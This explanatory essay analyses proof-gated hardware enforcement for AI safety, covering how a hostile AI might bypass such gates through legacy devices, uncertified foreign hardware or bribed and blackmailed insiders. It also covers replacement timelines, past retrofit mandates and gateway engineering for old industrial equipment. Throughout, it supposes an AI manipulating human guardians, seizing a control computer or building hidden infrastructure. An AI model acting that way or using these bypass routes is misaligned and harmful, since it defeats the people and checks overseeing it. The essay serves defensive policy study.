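# Ways Around Proof-Gated Hardware: Old Devices, New Fabrication and Human Intermediaries

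## What is proof-gated enforcement, and how could it be bypassed?

Proof-gated enforcement is a proposal for making dangerous machines follow human rules even when an untrustworthy AI system gives them orders. A DNA synthesizer, a military drone or a rack of AI chips would act only after a small trusted program had verified a mathematical proof that the action obeys a fixed rule. Even an AI far more intelligent than the people who wrote the rule could not produce a valid proof that a forbidden action obeys it.

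The proposal in this form comes from *Provably Safe Systems*, by Tegmark and Omohundro (2023). Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro heads an organisation called Beneficial AI Research. Both thought that training AI systems to behave well was worthwhile but would not be enough, especially once anyone could download and alter an open model. They wanted a safeguard that would also hold against a hostile AI, so they proposed constraining the machines through which it acts. In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described the aim as making harm impossible under the laws of physics, rather than only trying to avoid it with ordinary guardrails. The following May, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark and Omohundro, defined a broader family of such approaches.

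Proof-gated enforcement is still a plan. Tegmark and Omohundro say that some of the components don't exist yet, and they list a usable theory of provably compliant hardware among the open problems.

The simplest objection to the plan is that, even if its mathematics is sound, an attacker could avoid the proof checker by finding a machine without one or a person willing to let them through.

### How a provable contract works

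A specification is a rule written in a formal language, precise enough that whether an action meets it is a mathematical question. "The arm stays inside this volume whenever the door is open" could become a specification, given a model of the arm and the door, but "Don't hurt anyone" is too vague. A proof is a string of symbols that derives a statement from accepted axioms, with each step following a fixed rule of inference. The checker is the program that confirms every step.

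Finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. *Regulating AGI*, a later essay by Omohundro, cites one of 708 lines. Either is short enough for one person to read in full. The scheme can therefore let an AI nobody trusts write the code and the proof, while humans keep the specification and the checker.

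A provable contract is secure hardware that checks that an action complies with a specification before allowing it. The name comes from "smart contracts", programs on a blockchain that make a payment when coded conditions are met. In Omohundro's essay, a participant submits an action together with a proof, and the contract executes the action if and only if the proof verifies. He calls the contract a gatekeeper between the AI and whatever it acts on.

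The 2023 paper defines provably compliant hardware in two slightly different ways. The main text describes it as hardware whose operation is governed by a provable contract, while the glossary includes any hardware that provably meets a formal specification, such as a lock that opens only for the correct key. The narrower definition in the main text is the relevant one for proof-gating, because a lock can meet the glossary's definition without containing a proof checker. A graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI) would count as compliant if it could run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof of its own compliance.

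The rules will need changing from time to time, and the update process is an obvious target for an attacker. Provable meta-contracts are meant to protect it by constraining how anyone may create or alter other contracts. One might define a voting procedure for updates, and another might require every contract to respect local law. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine one at the highest level that encodes basic human values.

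### One request, from command to refusal

Take a DNA synthesizer, a machine that builds strands of DNA from a sequence somebody sends it. Suppose its rule is that it may build a sequence only if an approved biosafety body has signed that exact sequence with a cryptographic key. (Checking signatures is among the things Tegmark and Omohundro say a provable contract can do.)

An AI system sends a command to build sequence *s*, along with a proof that *s* satisfies the rule. Here the proof must include the signature and the steps showing that the signature matches both *s* and the body's public key. The command and proof go to a sealed module that holds the specification, the checker and the keys that unlock the rest of the machine. If the checker confirms that every step of the proof follows and that the last line is the required statement about *s*, the module passes the command to the pumps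 and valves, and synthesis begins.

Now suppose *s* is part of a dangerous virus and nobody has signed it. If the AI sends the command without a proof, the module drops it. If the AI attaches a signature that the body once gave to a harmless sequence, the check fails because the signature doesn't match *s*. If the AI adds a long explanation that the order is for vaccine research, the pumps still don't run, because the explanation isn't a derivation of the required statement. At this interface, the AI could succeed only by breaking the signature scheme itself.

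Someone with physical access could try to open the case. To counter this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper detection, in which sensors for temperature, radiation, acceleration, pressure and other conditions trigger "zeroisation", the deletion of cryptographic keys, when they register an intrusion. A synthesizer that has lost its keys is useless to both the intruder and its owner, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that anyone who only wants to disable machines could exploit this.

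The signature rule is modest. In their bioterrorism example, Tegmark and Omohundro go further and require a proof that what the machine makes is safe for humans, which critics find implausible. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, likened this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It is hard to disagree, since so much of human genetics is not yet understood. The signature rule avoids that criticism only by leaving the judgement about harm to whoever holds the signing key.

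### The requirement that a bypass breaks

Computer security has had a name for this kind of gate since the early 1970s. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. His panel recommended building on the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach other programs, data or devices with a list of what the user may do. It had to meet three requirements, in this order:

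1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Proof-gating does very well on size. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) takes "small enough" to mean small enough to be proved correct, and a checker of a few hundred lines could plausibly meet that standard. Tamper-proofing is a hard engineering problem, but many groups are working on it. The bypass objection is that the checker might not be "always invoked".

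Anderson gives an example of how that requirement can fail even when the hardware works. The HIS 635, a Honeywell computer of the period, had hardware that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. If the operating system is counted as part of the guard, Anderson argued, the guard has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely.

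He concluded from this that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. The same reasoning applies to physical machines. A synthesizer that the mandate exempts because of its age also becomes part of the security apparatus, even though it has no checker or tamper sensors.

Enforcement is easier inside a computer, because a designer can lay out the processor and memory so that every program has to go through the monitor. Nobody designed the world's laboratories and workshops that way. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their hardware guarantees to laws of physics, since compliant hardware can no more run forbidden code than the universe can host a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is fair enough for the hardware itself, but unlike a physical law, a provable contract holds only where somebody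 has installed it.

### From a safe device to a safe outcome

A proof about a gated device D gives a device guarantee, which is that D never does some harmful act X, such as releasing an engineered virus, as long as the hardware behaves as its formal model describes. People want the regime to provide an outcome guarantee, which is that X never happens at all, but that does not follow from a proof about D, however good the proof is.

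The missing premise concerns routes. Call any sequence of steps that ends in X a route, and let R be the set of all such routes. For each gated device *g*, let B(*g*) be the routes on which *g* would have to do something its specification forbids. Between them, the proofs close every route that lies in at least one of these sets. They therefore rule out X exactly when

R ⊆ ⋃ B(*g*),

which is to say, when every possible route to X runs into a gate that stops it. A single open route is enough to defeat the outcome guarantee, and closing a thousand others does not restore it.

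Coverage is the share of the routes to a given harm that pass through a gated device. An outcome guarantee needs 100 percent coverage and a rule at each gate that forbids the right thing. The second condition can fail even if every machine has a checker. In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 critique of the proposal, one commenter imagined a program that sends only innocuous, permitted messages, which happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. It looks feasible to prove that the program follows its specification, but proving that it breaks nothing else would require a model of everything it might interact with. Bypass is a separate problem, which remains even if the specifications are perfect.

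Full coverage does not require a gate on every step, because a gate on any step that nobody can skip closes the route. A regime could leave most of the equipment involved in making a virus ungated if it gated every way of obtaining the DNA. But it would have to gate every machine that can make the DNA, wherever it is and whoever owns it.

Tegmark and Omohundro's main theoretical argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. They add that even the largest computers have finitely many states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. If this is right, it explains why a machine without a proof is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the world is safe once some of its machines have proofs.

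### Old machines, outside machines and people

The simplest bypass is to use an old machine, and this works even when the proof system has no faults. For example, a university laboratory might have bought its synthesizer the year before the mandate took effect. That machine would have no checker but would still work, so anyone who got an afternoon alone with it could make anything it can produce.

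New machines can also come from outside the regime. A factory in a country that never adopted the rule can make ordinary controller chips, and a workshop somewhere can build a drone around one. Certification helps honest buyers identify drones with a working checker, but it can't physically stop a drone without one.

People with authority over the system are another weakness. An official at the biosafety body might sign a dangerous sequence because someone has bribed him, threatened his family or sent him a convincing message in his director's name. The signature is genuine and the proof is valid, so the synthesizer starts up. The check still ran, so strictly speaking Anderson's "always invoked" requirement holds. The failure lies outside the reference monitor, because Anderson's concept presupposes that the system correctly identifies its users and that other measures protect the building,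 the terminals and the communication lines. An insider who can switch the checker off for maintenance, however, does break "always invoked".

Tegmark and Omohundro cite this weakness as a reason for their design. They expect AI systems to be capable of persuading, bribing or blackmailing the small groups of people who now guard dangerous facilities. In his later essay, Omohundro wants humans to "define the loop" instead of sitting inside it. That would remove people from individual decisions, but someone would still write the specifications and vote under the meta-contracts, and under a signature rule someone would still hold the key.

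### The bioterror plot and the coverage it assumes

The 2023 paper's strongest claim about coverage concerns a scenario from an overview of AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. In it, a terrorist group uses an advanced AI to design a virus and plan its manufacture. The group hires a chemistry lab to synthesize the DNA and put it into a protein shell, releases the virus over a populated area from AI-controlled drones, and then has AI accounts spread its message on social media. Tegmark and Omohundro write that provably safe infrastructure could stop such an attack "at every stage", and they list six checks. The last column below shows what each check would need to leave no gap.

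| Part of the plot | Check in the 2023 paper | What full coverage would take |
|---|---|---|
| An AI designs the virus | The design AI produces only designs that are provably safe for humans | Every capable design model, including copies people have already downloaded |
| The AI runs on GPUs | Data-centre GPUs execute only programs with a safety certificate | Every GPU that can run the model, in a data centre or not |
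| Someone supplies the GPUs | Chip plants sell no GPU without provable safety checks | Every plant able to make such chips, in every country |
| A lab makes the DNA | Synthesis machines do not operate without a proof of safety | Every synthesizer, including those older than the rule |
| Drones spread the virus | Control systems allow no flight without a proof of safety | Every drone able to carry the load, home-built ones included |
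| Bots spread the message | Accounts need a proof of humanness | Every platform with a large audience |

Some of the six checks matter more than others. The bot check comes after the virus is released, so it limits the propaganda but doesn't help the victims. The drone check matters only if the group uses drones. The checks on AI models and chips constrain only a group that can't get an ungated model and ungated hardware to run it on. The synthesis step looks the hardest to skip in this plot, so much depends on how many synthesizers the rule doesn't cover. A single country that stays out of the regime could open several gaps at once by supplying uncertified chips, synthesizers and drones, and a group based there might face none of the first five checks.

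So "at every stage" depends on coverage close to total, and the paper's policy language is consistent with that. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global industry standard and for provable contracts on "every sensitive device". They compare the arrangement with drug approval, except that enforcement would be automatic. The law would require all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs no code without a proof of compliance. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI. Bayesian Investor's *Provably Safe AI* (2023), a sympathetic blog post, summarizes the plan in six steps. The first five are technical work and the sixth is the hardware mandate, so completing the first five would not gate any more devices in a country that declined the mandate.

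Omohundro's later essay puts the gate at a slightly different point. He concedes that as long as people have free access to untracked computers, they will be able to run and modify whatever models they like. But he argues that a model generally does harm through its actions in the physical and social world, and seldom just by running, so the checks can be placed where it acts. This makes it somewhat less important to control every GPU and more important to control every synthesizer, drone and robot, which are different products from different industries.

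In the exchange under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro also expected a challenging transition in which older systems, not designed for verification, would be open to attack. He thought that replacing them with provably safe systems might involve "great hardship and loss of life". When another participant suggested that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight, he replied that his designs for a safe end state require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and that the risk is probably highest before the world reaches that state.

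## How long would uncertified devices stay in use after a mandate?

Even if every DNA synthesizer, drone and AI chip sold after a mandate had a working proof checker, the machines sold before it would still work. The old stock of computers might take fifteen years to dwindle to a few percent. For laboratory and industrial equipment, it could take more than forty years, unless the law also made owners alter or scrap what they have.

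### The arithmetic of replacement

Those figures come from a simple stock-turnover model. Assume that the number of devices in use stays constant, that every new device is certified, and that owners scrap devices at a constant rate, whatever their age. Let L be the mean life of a device in years, and u(t) the share still uncertified t years after the mandate. Each year a fraction 1/L of the remaining old devices goes out of service, so du/dt = −u/L, and therefore

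u(t) = e^(−t/L).

A mean life of five years is a reasonable guess for a computer, and fifteen for a piece of industrial equipment.

| Years after the mandate | Uncertified share, L = 5 | Uncertified share, L = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 72% |
| 10 | 14% | 51% |
| 20 | 2% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 14% |

Out of every million industrial controllers with a mean life of fifteen years, about 513,000 would still have no checker after ten years, and 135,000 after thirty. In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a 2024 post by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, Omohundro pointed to Sinkclose, a security flaw in AMD processors going back to 2006. The press report he linked put the number of affected chips at hundreds of millions. Even if only 100 million of those chips were in use, with a mean life of five years, about 13.5 million would still be running a decade after certified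 chips replaced them in shops.

Solving the formula for time, the uncertified share falls to f after L ln(1/f) years. Reaching 95 percent certified takes three mean lives, which is 15 years for the computers and 45 for the controllers. But an outcome guarantee fails if a single route stays open, so the time until the last old device goes out of use may matter more. If N devices were in use at the start, the expected number still in use drops below one after L ln N years. For a million devices with a fifteen-year mean life, that is 207 years.

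The 207-year figure is too long to serve as a forecast, because most machines wear out and old ones leave use faster than the formula implies. If every device lasted exactly fifteen years and the ages were evenly spread, the uncertified share would fall in a straight line, to 33 percent after ten years and zero after fifteen. Real equipment probably falls between this case and the formula.

Other errors make the model underestimate how long uncertified devices stay in use. A proof checker restricts what owners can do, which gives them a reason to repair an old machine rather than buy a new one, and this raises L. Buyers may also stock up on uncertified devices before the deadline. Finally, the model treats scrapping as random, but someone who wants an unchecked synthesizer for a bad purpose will take good care of it.

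### How safety features spread through the car fleet

Cars are a good test of the model because insurers track which safety features are on the road as well as which are on sale. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which American insurers fund, publishes forecasts that include *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). It has found that a new feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles on the road. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported the institute's estimates for two older features, shown here beside the model's results for L = 15.

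| Share of vehicles with the feature | Electronic stability control | Side airbags | Model, L = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| 95% | 34 years | 31 years | 45 years |

Stability control spread through the real fleet more slowly than in the model at first, and faster toward the end. The start was slower because manufacturers often put a new feature on a few luxury cars first, while the model assumes that every new car has it from the first day. Wear would produce the faster finish, because by the time half the fleet has stability control, most of the cars without it are old and close to being scrapped.

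A mandate on new sales could remove most of the slow start, but it couldn't do much about the devices already in use. CollisionWeek, another trade publication, reported in 2023 that 14 manufacturers, making up most of the industry, had fitted automatic emergency braking to 95 percent of their new vehicles by September 2022, six years after a voluntary agreement. Yet the institute projected, according to Automotive Fleet, that 95 percent of all registered vehicles in the US would have the feature only in 2045, another 23 years later, because of the cars already on the road.

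Some owners also keep old cars when safer ones are available. Six years after American testers introduced a crash test for the driver's front corner, 14 percent of the fleet had a good rating on it, according to Automotive Fleet. For an older frontal test, the share was 64 percent after 23 years. The law does not require these ratings, so the figures better reflect the pace of voluntary change than of change under a mandate.

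The car figures may understate how long uncertified devices would stay in use under a proof-gating mandate, because better brakes protect the person who buys them, while a proof checker mostly protects other people. Uncertified machines would also appeal to the people the rule is meant to stop, much as car thieves can target older cars without engine immobilisers.

### Mandates that reached old equipment

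Legislators can require owners to change old machines instead of waiting for the machines to wear out. Three American mandates did this, with considerably different results.

| Mandate | Law or rule | First deadline | Completion | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control | October 2008 | End of 2015 | December 2020 | Immature technology, radio spectrum, few suppliers |
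| ADS-B Out in aircraft | May 2010 | 1 January 2020 | January 2020, with exceptions | No general delay, after almost ten years' notice |
| Digital television | 1997, with a firm date set in February 2006 | End of 2006, with an escape clause | 12 June 2009 for full-power stations | Households without equipment, and a shortage of coupons |

Positive train control automatically stops a train before certain kinds of collision or derailment. Congress required it five weeks after a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The railways had to design equipment that would work on each other's tracks, buy radio spectrum and put up thousands of antennas. As the 2015 deadline approached, they warned that they would have to suspend services if the law didn't change. Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years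 for railways that had made enough progress. The job took twelve years. A regulator can't credibly threaten to shut down a country's railways, and the same would be true of power grids and hospitals.

ADS-B Out is a radio unit that broadcasts an aircraft's position. In 2010, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a rule barring aircraft without the unit from most busy airspace. The FAA kept to the rule's deadline, helped by the long notice and by how easily it could enforce the ban. Some aircraft still went without a unit. Gliders and balloons without electrical systems were exempt, and owners who stayed out of the covered airspace never had to buy one. Some airlines also got extra years to replace old satellite receivers.

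The switch to digital television affected far more devices. The 1997 law set 2006 as the end date for analogue broadcasts, but allowed stations to continue them in any market where too few households could receive digital ones. Congress replaced this with a firm date, 17 February 2009, and offered each household two $40 coupons towards converter boxes for old sets. The coupon money ran short that January, millions of requests went on a waiting list, and Congress postponed the date by four months. On 12 June the full-power stations stopped analogue transmission, and an old set with no converter, cable or satellite service could no longer receive them.

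The television transition needed no home inspections because broadcasters controlled the signal that old sets depended on, the replacement part was cheap, and the government paid for most of it. It is hard to find an equivalent for proof-gating, because an old synthesizer needs chemicals but not a broadcast that a regulator can switch off.

The fastest retrofit of this kind was the reinforced cockpit door. After the attacks of September 2001, the FAA issued a new standard in January 2002, and US airlines met it by the April 2003 deadline, about fifteen months later. There were few airlines, they all needed a licence to fly, the change involved one component, and federal money covered part of the bill. Positive train control took twelve years, mostly because the engineering was harder and more things had to work together. Public demand alone doesn't explain the difference, since both changes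 followed a disaster that the public remembered.

### Grandfathering

More often, new rules exempt equipment that people already own or that manufacturers have already sold, which is called grandfathering. For example, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, and a product placed on the market before that date is exempt from them unless somebody substantially modifies it afterwards.

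The exemption applies to individual units, not to models, so a manufacturer can't keep producing an old design forever just because it first went on sale in 2026. Manufacturers must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their older products. But the owner of an old controller has no duty to replace it, and the Act exempts identical spare parts, which help keep old machines running. An upgrade that counts as a substantial modification brings the product under the full requirements, so an owner may prefer not to upgrade.

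Legislators have decent reasons to exempt devices already in use. The owner bought the machine lawfully, the manufacturer may no longer exist, and replacing a working controller can mean stopping the plant around it. The exemption is sensible for ordinary cybersecurity, because every secure device sold reduces the total damage a little. It is much worse for a regime meant to guarantee an outcome, because a grandfathered synthesizer remains legal to use and can still produce what the regime is meant to prevent.

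The legal duty Tegmark and Omohundro describe falls on providers of hardware. They don't propose to exempt existing devices, but someone who already has a rack of chips in a warehouse may not count as a provider. A cloud company renting out old chips presumably would. To cover private owners, a regime would also need a rule against possessing or using the old hardware and a way to find it.

### Computers already in people's hands

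Computing hardware has the shorter life of the two cases in the model, but it is still a difficult case because old machines can do more each year. AI laboratories distil large models by training small ones to reproduce much of what the large ones can do. Omohundro notes that small models already run on phones, and that people can run and retrain open models on inexpensive consumer hardware. He also mentions that a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) can run on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer costing about $90.

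Uncertified chips' share of the world's computing power could fall quickly as data centres fill up with newer chips, even as people become able to do more with each uncertified one. A computer exempted from the mandate as too weak might be able to run a dangerous model a few years later. Stock-turnover formulas don't apply to the models themselves, because model files don't wear out and anybody can copy them. Meta reports more than a billion downloads of its Llama models.

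Omohundro concedes that "software can be easily upgraded but hardware is much more costly to change." But he thinks software could compensate for some hardware flaws. Many memory chips, for instance, are vulnerable to Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip. An AI could rewrite programs so that they provably never access memory in the dangerous patterns, and the flawed chips could stay in service.

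The rewritten software is useful for protecting a computer whose owner wants protection, but it wouldn't stop someone from running a forbidden model on an old graphics card they own. That owner has no reason to install software that would block the model, and the old card has no checker to enforce the block.

### Phasing, faster redesign and the next disaster

Proponents accept that older systems will be vulnerable in the meantime, but reply that a well-planned transition could go much faster than ordinary replacement.

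One option is to phase the mandate. The first targets on Tegmark and Omohundro's list, nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, are more like cockpit doors than televisions, since governments own or license most of them and know where they are. AI chips come next, along with their factories and supply chains. Control of that sector could be used to limit how fast frontier AI advances, which would allow more time for everything else. But in the stock-turnover model, delaying the mandate for a class of equipment by five years leaves 40 percent more uncertified units at any later date if the equipment's mean life is fifteen years, and 2.7 times as many if it is five.

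Goldhaber and Omohundro also reply that AI will do the redesign. They estimate that a software team in 2024 might need a year to build and test a safe control system for an industrial process, while an AI tool two years later might generate a formally verified one in an afternoon. In their optimistic scenario, which starts in 2025, groups feed their existing code and documents to such a tool and get back secure replacements, and chipmakers use it to produce provably secure chips for every function.

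Even if that is right for software, the evidence on physical design is discouraging so far. One of the projects on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the wider programme, bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that it wouldn't happen. The supporter wins only if someone produces a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and the lock then survives expert attempts to pick it through 2027. In a later comment the supporter put his own chances below 10 percent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start in the previous six months and none had. A lock is also much simpler than a tamper-proof synthesizer. However, the bet may be better evidence of how few people tried than of how hard the task is.

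A commenter under the same post thought that, even with powerful AI assistance, the optimistic scenario would need at least "a 5-10-year Manhattan project". Omohundro answered that AIs will do most of the work if AI advances as quickly as some forecasters expect. The commenter accepted this but worried more about how long it would take to change people's behavior and upgrade existing infrastructure, "especially when it's physical".

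The commenter seems to me to have identified the crux, and the model makes it easy to see. If D is the number of years before certified products are ready for sale, the time until only a share f of devices remains uncertified is

T = D + L ln(1/f).

Better AI design tools shorten D. With L = 15 and a target of 5 percent, cutting D from ten years to one reduces the total from 55 years to 46. To reduce it much further, AI would have to make replacement so cheap that owners scrap working machines early. That is conceivable with enough robots and automated factories, but it is a much stronger claim than that AI can write proofs.

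The forecasts in the post leave even less time to replace old devices. Goldhaber and Omohundro start from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. If every new device had carried a checker from August 2024, when the post appeared, then under the model 45 percent of computers and 77 percent of industrial equipment would still be uncertified in August 2028.

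Goldhaber and Omohundro also think that societies usually act only after harm has occurred, and that an AI-powered attack on a power grid or the financial system would create a huge demand for secure infrastructure. They therefore want plans and small demonstration networks ready beforehand. This is good advice, and the railways' experience supports it, since they spent much of their twelve years designing a system that the law already required. Omohundro also cited how fast Microsoft, Meta and Google were building data centres as a sign of what companies can do when they want to. But those companies were adding new equipment that they expected to profit from, which is easier than persuading millions of owners to give up equipment that works.

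Omohundro gave a less hopeful example in August 2024, when he cited a news report that hackers had found vulnerabilities in American voting machines too late to fix them before the election. He remarked that people had been trying to secure those machines for decades. The machines remained vulnerable even though governments buy them, the flaws were public, and there was clear demand for security. A faster route would be to add the missing part to old controllers and synthesizers from outside, as the converter box did for old televisions.

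## Can old equipment be gated without replacing it?

Engineers can gate some old machines from outside. If a machine receives commands over a cable, they can insert a small computer, called a bump-in-the-wire gateway, into the cable to block forbidden commands. This could stop a hostile AI on the network from wrecking a pump or a circuit breaker, but it offers much less protection against someone who owns the machine or can walk up to it.

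Most work on these gateways concerns operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment in power grids, waterworks and factories. Tsang and Smith (2008), in *YASIR*, put the expected life of much of this equipment at 20 to 50 years and concluded that utilities couldn't afford to throw it away, so would have to add security to it for decades. Many old controllers obey any correctly formatted command, whoever sent it. In April 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* that most OT networks still run without authentication or encryption.

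### How a gateway handles a command

A gateway between a controller and a machine deals with each message in four steps:

1. It receives the message on the side facing the network.
2. A parser splits the message into fields, such as the machine's address, whether the command reads or changes a setting, which setting it concerns, and the new value.
3. A checker compares those fields with a rule, or verifies a signature, or does both.
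4. If the check succeeds, the gateway passes the command to the machine. Otherwise it drops the command and, ideally, alerts an operator.

The machine needs no new software, because the messages that reach it look the same as before.

The parser needs as much care as the checker, since it is the first thing to handle whatever an attacker sends. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, advises operators to let through only messages with expected structures and values. If a field contains encoded data, the gateway should decode it and check the contents too. Programmers can also use EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, to generate a parser with a machine-checked proof that it accepts exactly the messages a format allows.

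Gateways differ in how much they check. The simplest kind only authenticates, confirming that a command came from someone with the right key. A filtering gateway also restricts which types of command it allows and what values they can contain. In full proof-gating, the gateway would check a proof that the command is safe, given a model of the machine and its current state.

### A pump with a pressure limit

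Suppose a waterworks has an old pump with a top speed of 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm), feeding a pipe that can withstand 8 bar of pressure. The pressure stays near 6 bar while the outlet valve is open, but if the valve is shut and the pump runs at full speed, the pressure reaches 10 bar and the pipe may burst.

Authentication would stop a stranger from sending the pump commands, but not an AI that had taken over the control-room computer, because that computer holds the key.

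A filter that rejects any speed above 1,400 rpm, whoever asks for it, would still allow too much pressure against a shut valve. That pressure rises roughly with the square of the speed, so at 1,400 rpm it would be 10 × (1,400/1,500)², or about 8.7 bar. An engineer could lower the cap to 1,340 rpm, which keeps the pressure just under 8 bar whether the valve is open or shut. The gateway would then need only one comparison and no information about the valve, but the waterworks would lose about a tenth of the pump's top speed, even when full speed is safe.

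To allow full speed when the valve is open, the gateway needs the valve's position, a model relating speed and flow to pressure, and limits on how quickly the valve can close and the pump can slow down. A proof could then show that full speed is safe for the next few seconds, after which the gateway needs a new reading. If the valve has started to close, the pump is already running too fast, and blocking further commands won't slow it. The gateway must either slow the pump or block the command that would close the valve.

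The proof also depends on the valve reading being true. In *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid*, Chan and Zhou (2021) studied how to protect old supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, which utilities use to run equipment remotely. They warned that compromised instruments can send false readings that mislead the control centre. At the waterworks, a false "valve open" reading would produce a valid proof for a command that bursts a pipe. A gateway that relies on old sensors therefore has to protect their messages as well as the commands.

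### Checking within three milliseconds

A one-second delay for a decision is usually acceptable for a pump, but not for parts of the power grid. When a relay detects a fault, it may send a message telling a circuit breaker to open before the fault damages equipment. IEC 61850, the international standard for substation communication, allows certain protection messages at most 3 milliseconds from end to end, according to *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, a Help Net Security news report on a CISA study from February 2026. Operators told CISA they feared that even signing these messages could take too long on devices with weak processors.

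Full proofs would take longer. If a gateway's checker got through a million proof steps a second, it could check 3,000 steps in 3 ms, with no time left for the network. Sending the proof could be slower still. Many old systems use serial lines, which carry one bit at a time. At 9,600 baud (here, bits per second), each byte takes about 1 ms, so a 10-kilobyte proof would take about ten seconds to arrive.

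Engineers would therefore have to do most of the proving in advance. Let S be a set of safe states of the machine, and for each state *s* in S, let C(*s*) be the commands the gateway will allow. The engineers prove once that

for every *s* in S and every *c* in C(*s*), next(*s*, *c*) is in S,

where next(*s*, *c*) is the state that follows the command. If the machine starts in a safe state, it then stays in one, as long as the model is right and nothing else changes the state. While the machine runs, the gateway only has to look up whether a command is on the allowed list for the current state, which may take a few comparisons. At that speed, proof-gating turns into command filtering with a proof that the filter's rules are safe.

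A controller could also prepare proofs in advance for its next few likely commands. *High Security with Low Latency in Legacy SCADA Systems*, by Solomakhin, Tsang and Smith, describes a similar method for authentication, in which a gateway predicts a message from past traffic and sends part of the encrypted version before the whole original has arrived. However, prediction works best on routine traffic, and a grid most needs a fast response when something unusual has happened.

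With breakers, it can also be dangerous for a gate to block every order it can't approve. A DNA synthesizer does no harm by staying idle, but a breaker that fails to open when ordered may let a fault destroy a transformer. The grid operator might let all orders to open through unchecked, but an attacker could then use them to cut off power.

### What happened when utilities tried retrofits

The American gas industry developed a bump-in-the-wire standard, AGA-12, in the 2000s. The American Gas Association's *Cryptographic Protection of SCADA Communications*, the first part of the standard, came from a task group that was told to provide a short-term retrofit first and a long-term solution later. In the retrofit, a module beside the controller encrypts each message and adds an authentication code, and a module beside the remote device checks and decrypts it. These modules protect the link but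 don't check whether a command is safe.

Ziolkowski (2007), in *AGA 12 Cryptography Can Reduce SCADA Cyber-Attack Risk At Low Cost*, told a conference that two manufacturers were selling the cryptographic modules for under $600. He thought it was time to start deploying them, but his slides also listed the work on the standard as "stalled". The modules had to work with about 150 protocols and many kinds of line. They could detect attempted attacks but didn't notify operators, because the developers had run out of time and money to add that feature. Buyers had no independent test to show whether a product met the standard.

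*AGA-12, Part 2 Performance Test Results* (Hadley, Huston and Edgar, August 2007) reports measurements from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The tests used equipment and polling patterns typical of electric utilities, which may request data several times every 2 to 4 seconds, whereas gas companies typically do so every 60 to 90 seconds. On a 2,400-baud line, even the best-performing modules added 416 ms to a request for data and almost a second to a control command, which needed two messages. At 19,200 baud, the added delays fell to 38 ms and 62 ms.

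When the control centre polled devices one after another, the delays accumulated. It received only 38 percent of its usual data at 1,200 baud and 74 percent at 19,200 baud. An electric utility would therefore get more trustworthy messages but a less current view of the grid. Hadley and colleagues couldn't test one vendor's modules with the other's, because the two companies had built theirs to different drafts of the standard.

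Much of the delay comes from holding back messages. In a typical secure design, the receiving module has to wait for the whole message and its authentication code before it releases anything to the machine. YASIR, the retrofit that Tsang and Smith designed, avoids most of the wait by using the old machine's own error check. The module passes bytes on as they arrive. If the authentication code is wrong, the module corrupts the end of the message so that the machine discards the message as a transmission error.

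The table compares the approaches using Tsang and Smith's byte counts, assuming a byte takes 1 ms to send at 9,600 baud and one-twelfth of that at 115,200.

| Retrofit method | Delay, 20-byte message at 9,600 baud | Delay, 250-byte message at 9,600 baud | Delay, 20-byte message at 115,200 baud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both modules wait for the whole message | 40 ms | 500 ms | 3.3 ms |
| AGA-12's fastest authenticated mode | 32 ms | 32 ms | 2.7 ms |
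| YASIR, at most | 18 ms | 18 ms | 1.5 ms |

AGA-12's fastest mode traded security for speed. A forged message had at least a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing as genuine. A later check could detect the forgery, but only after the module had sent the message on.

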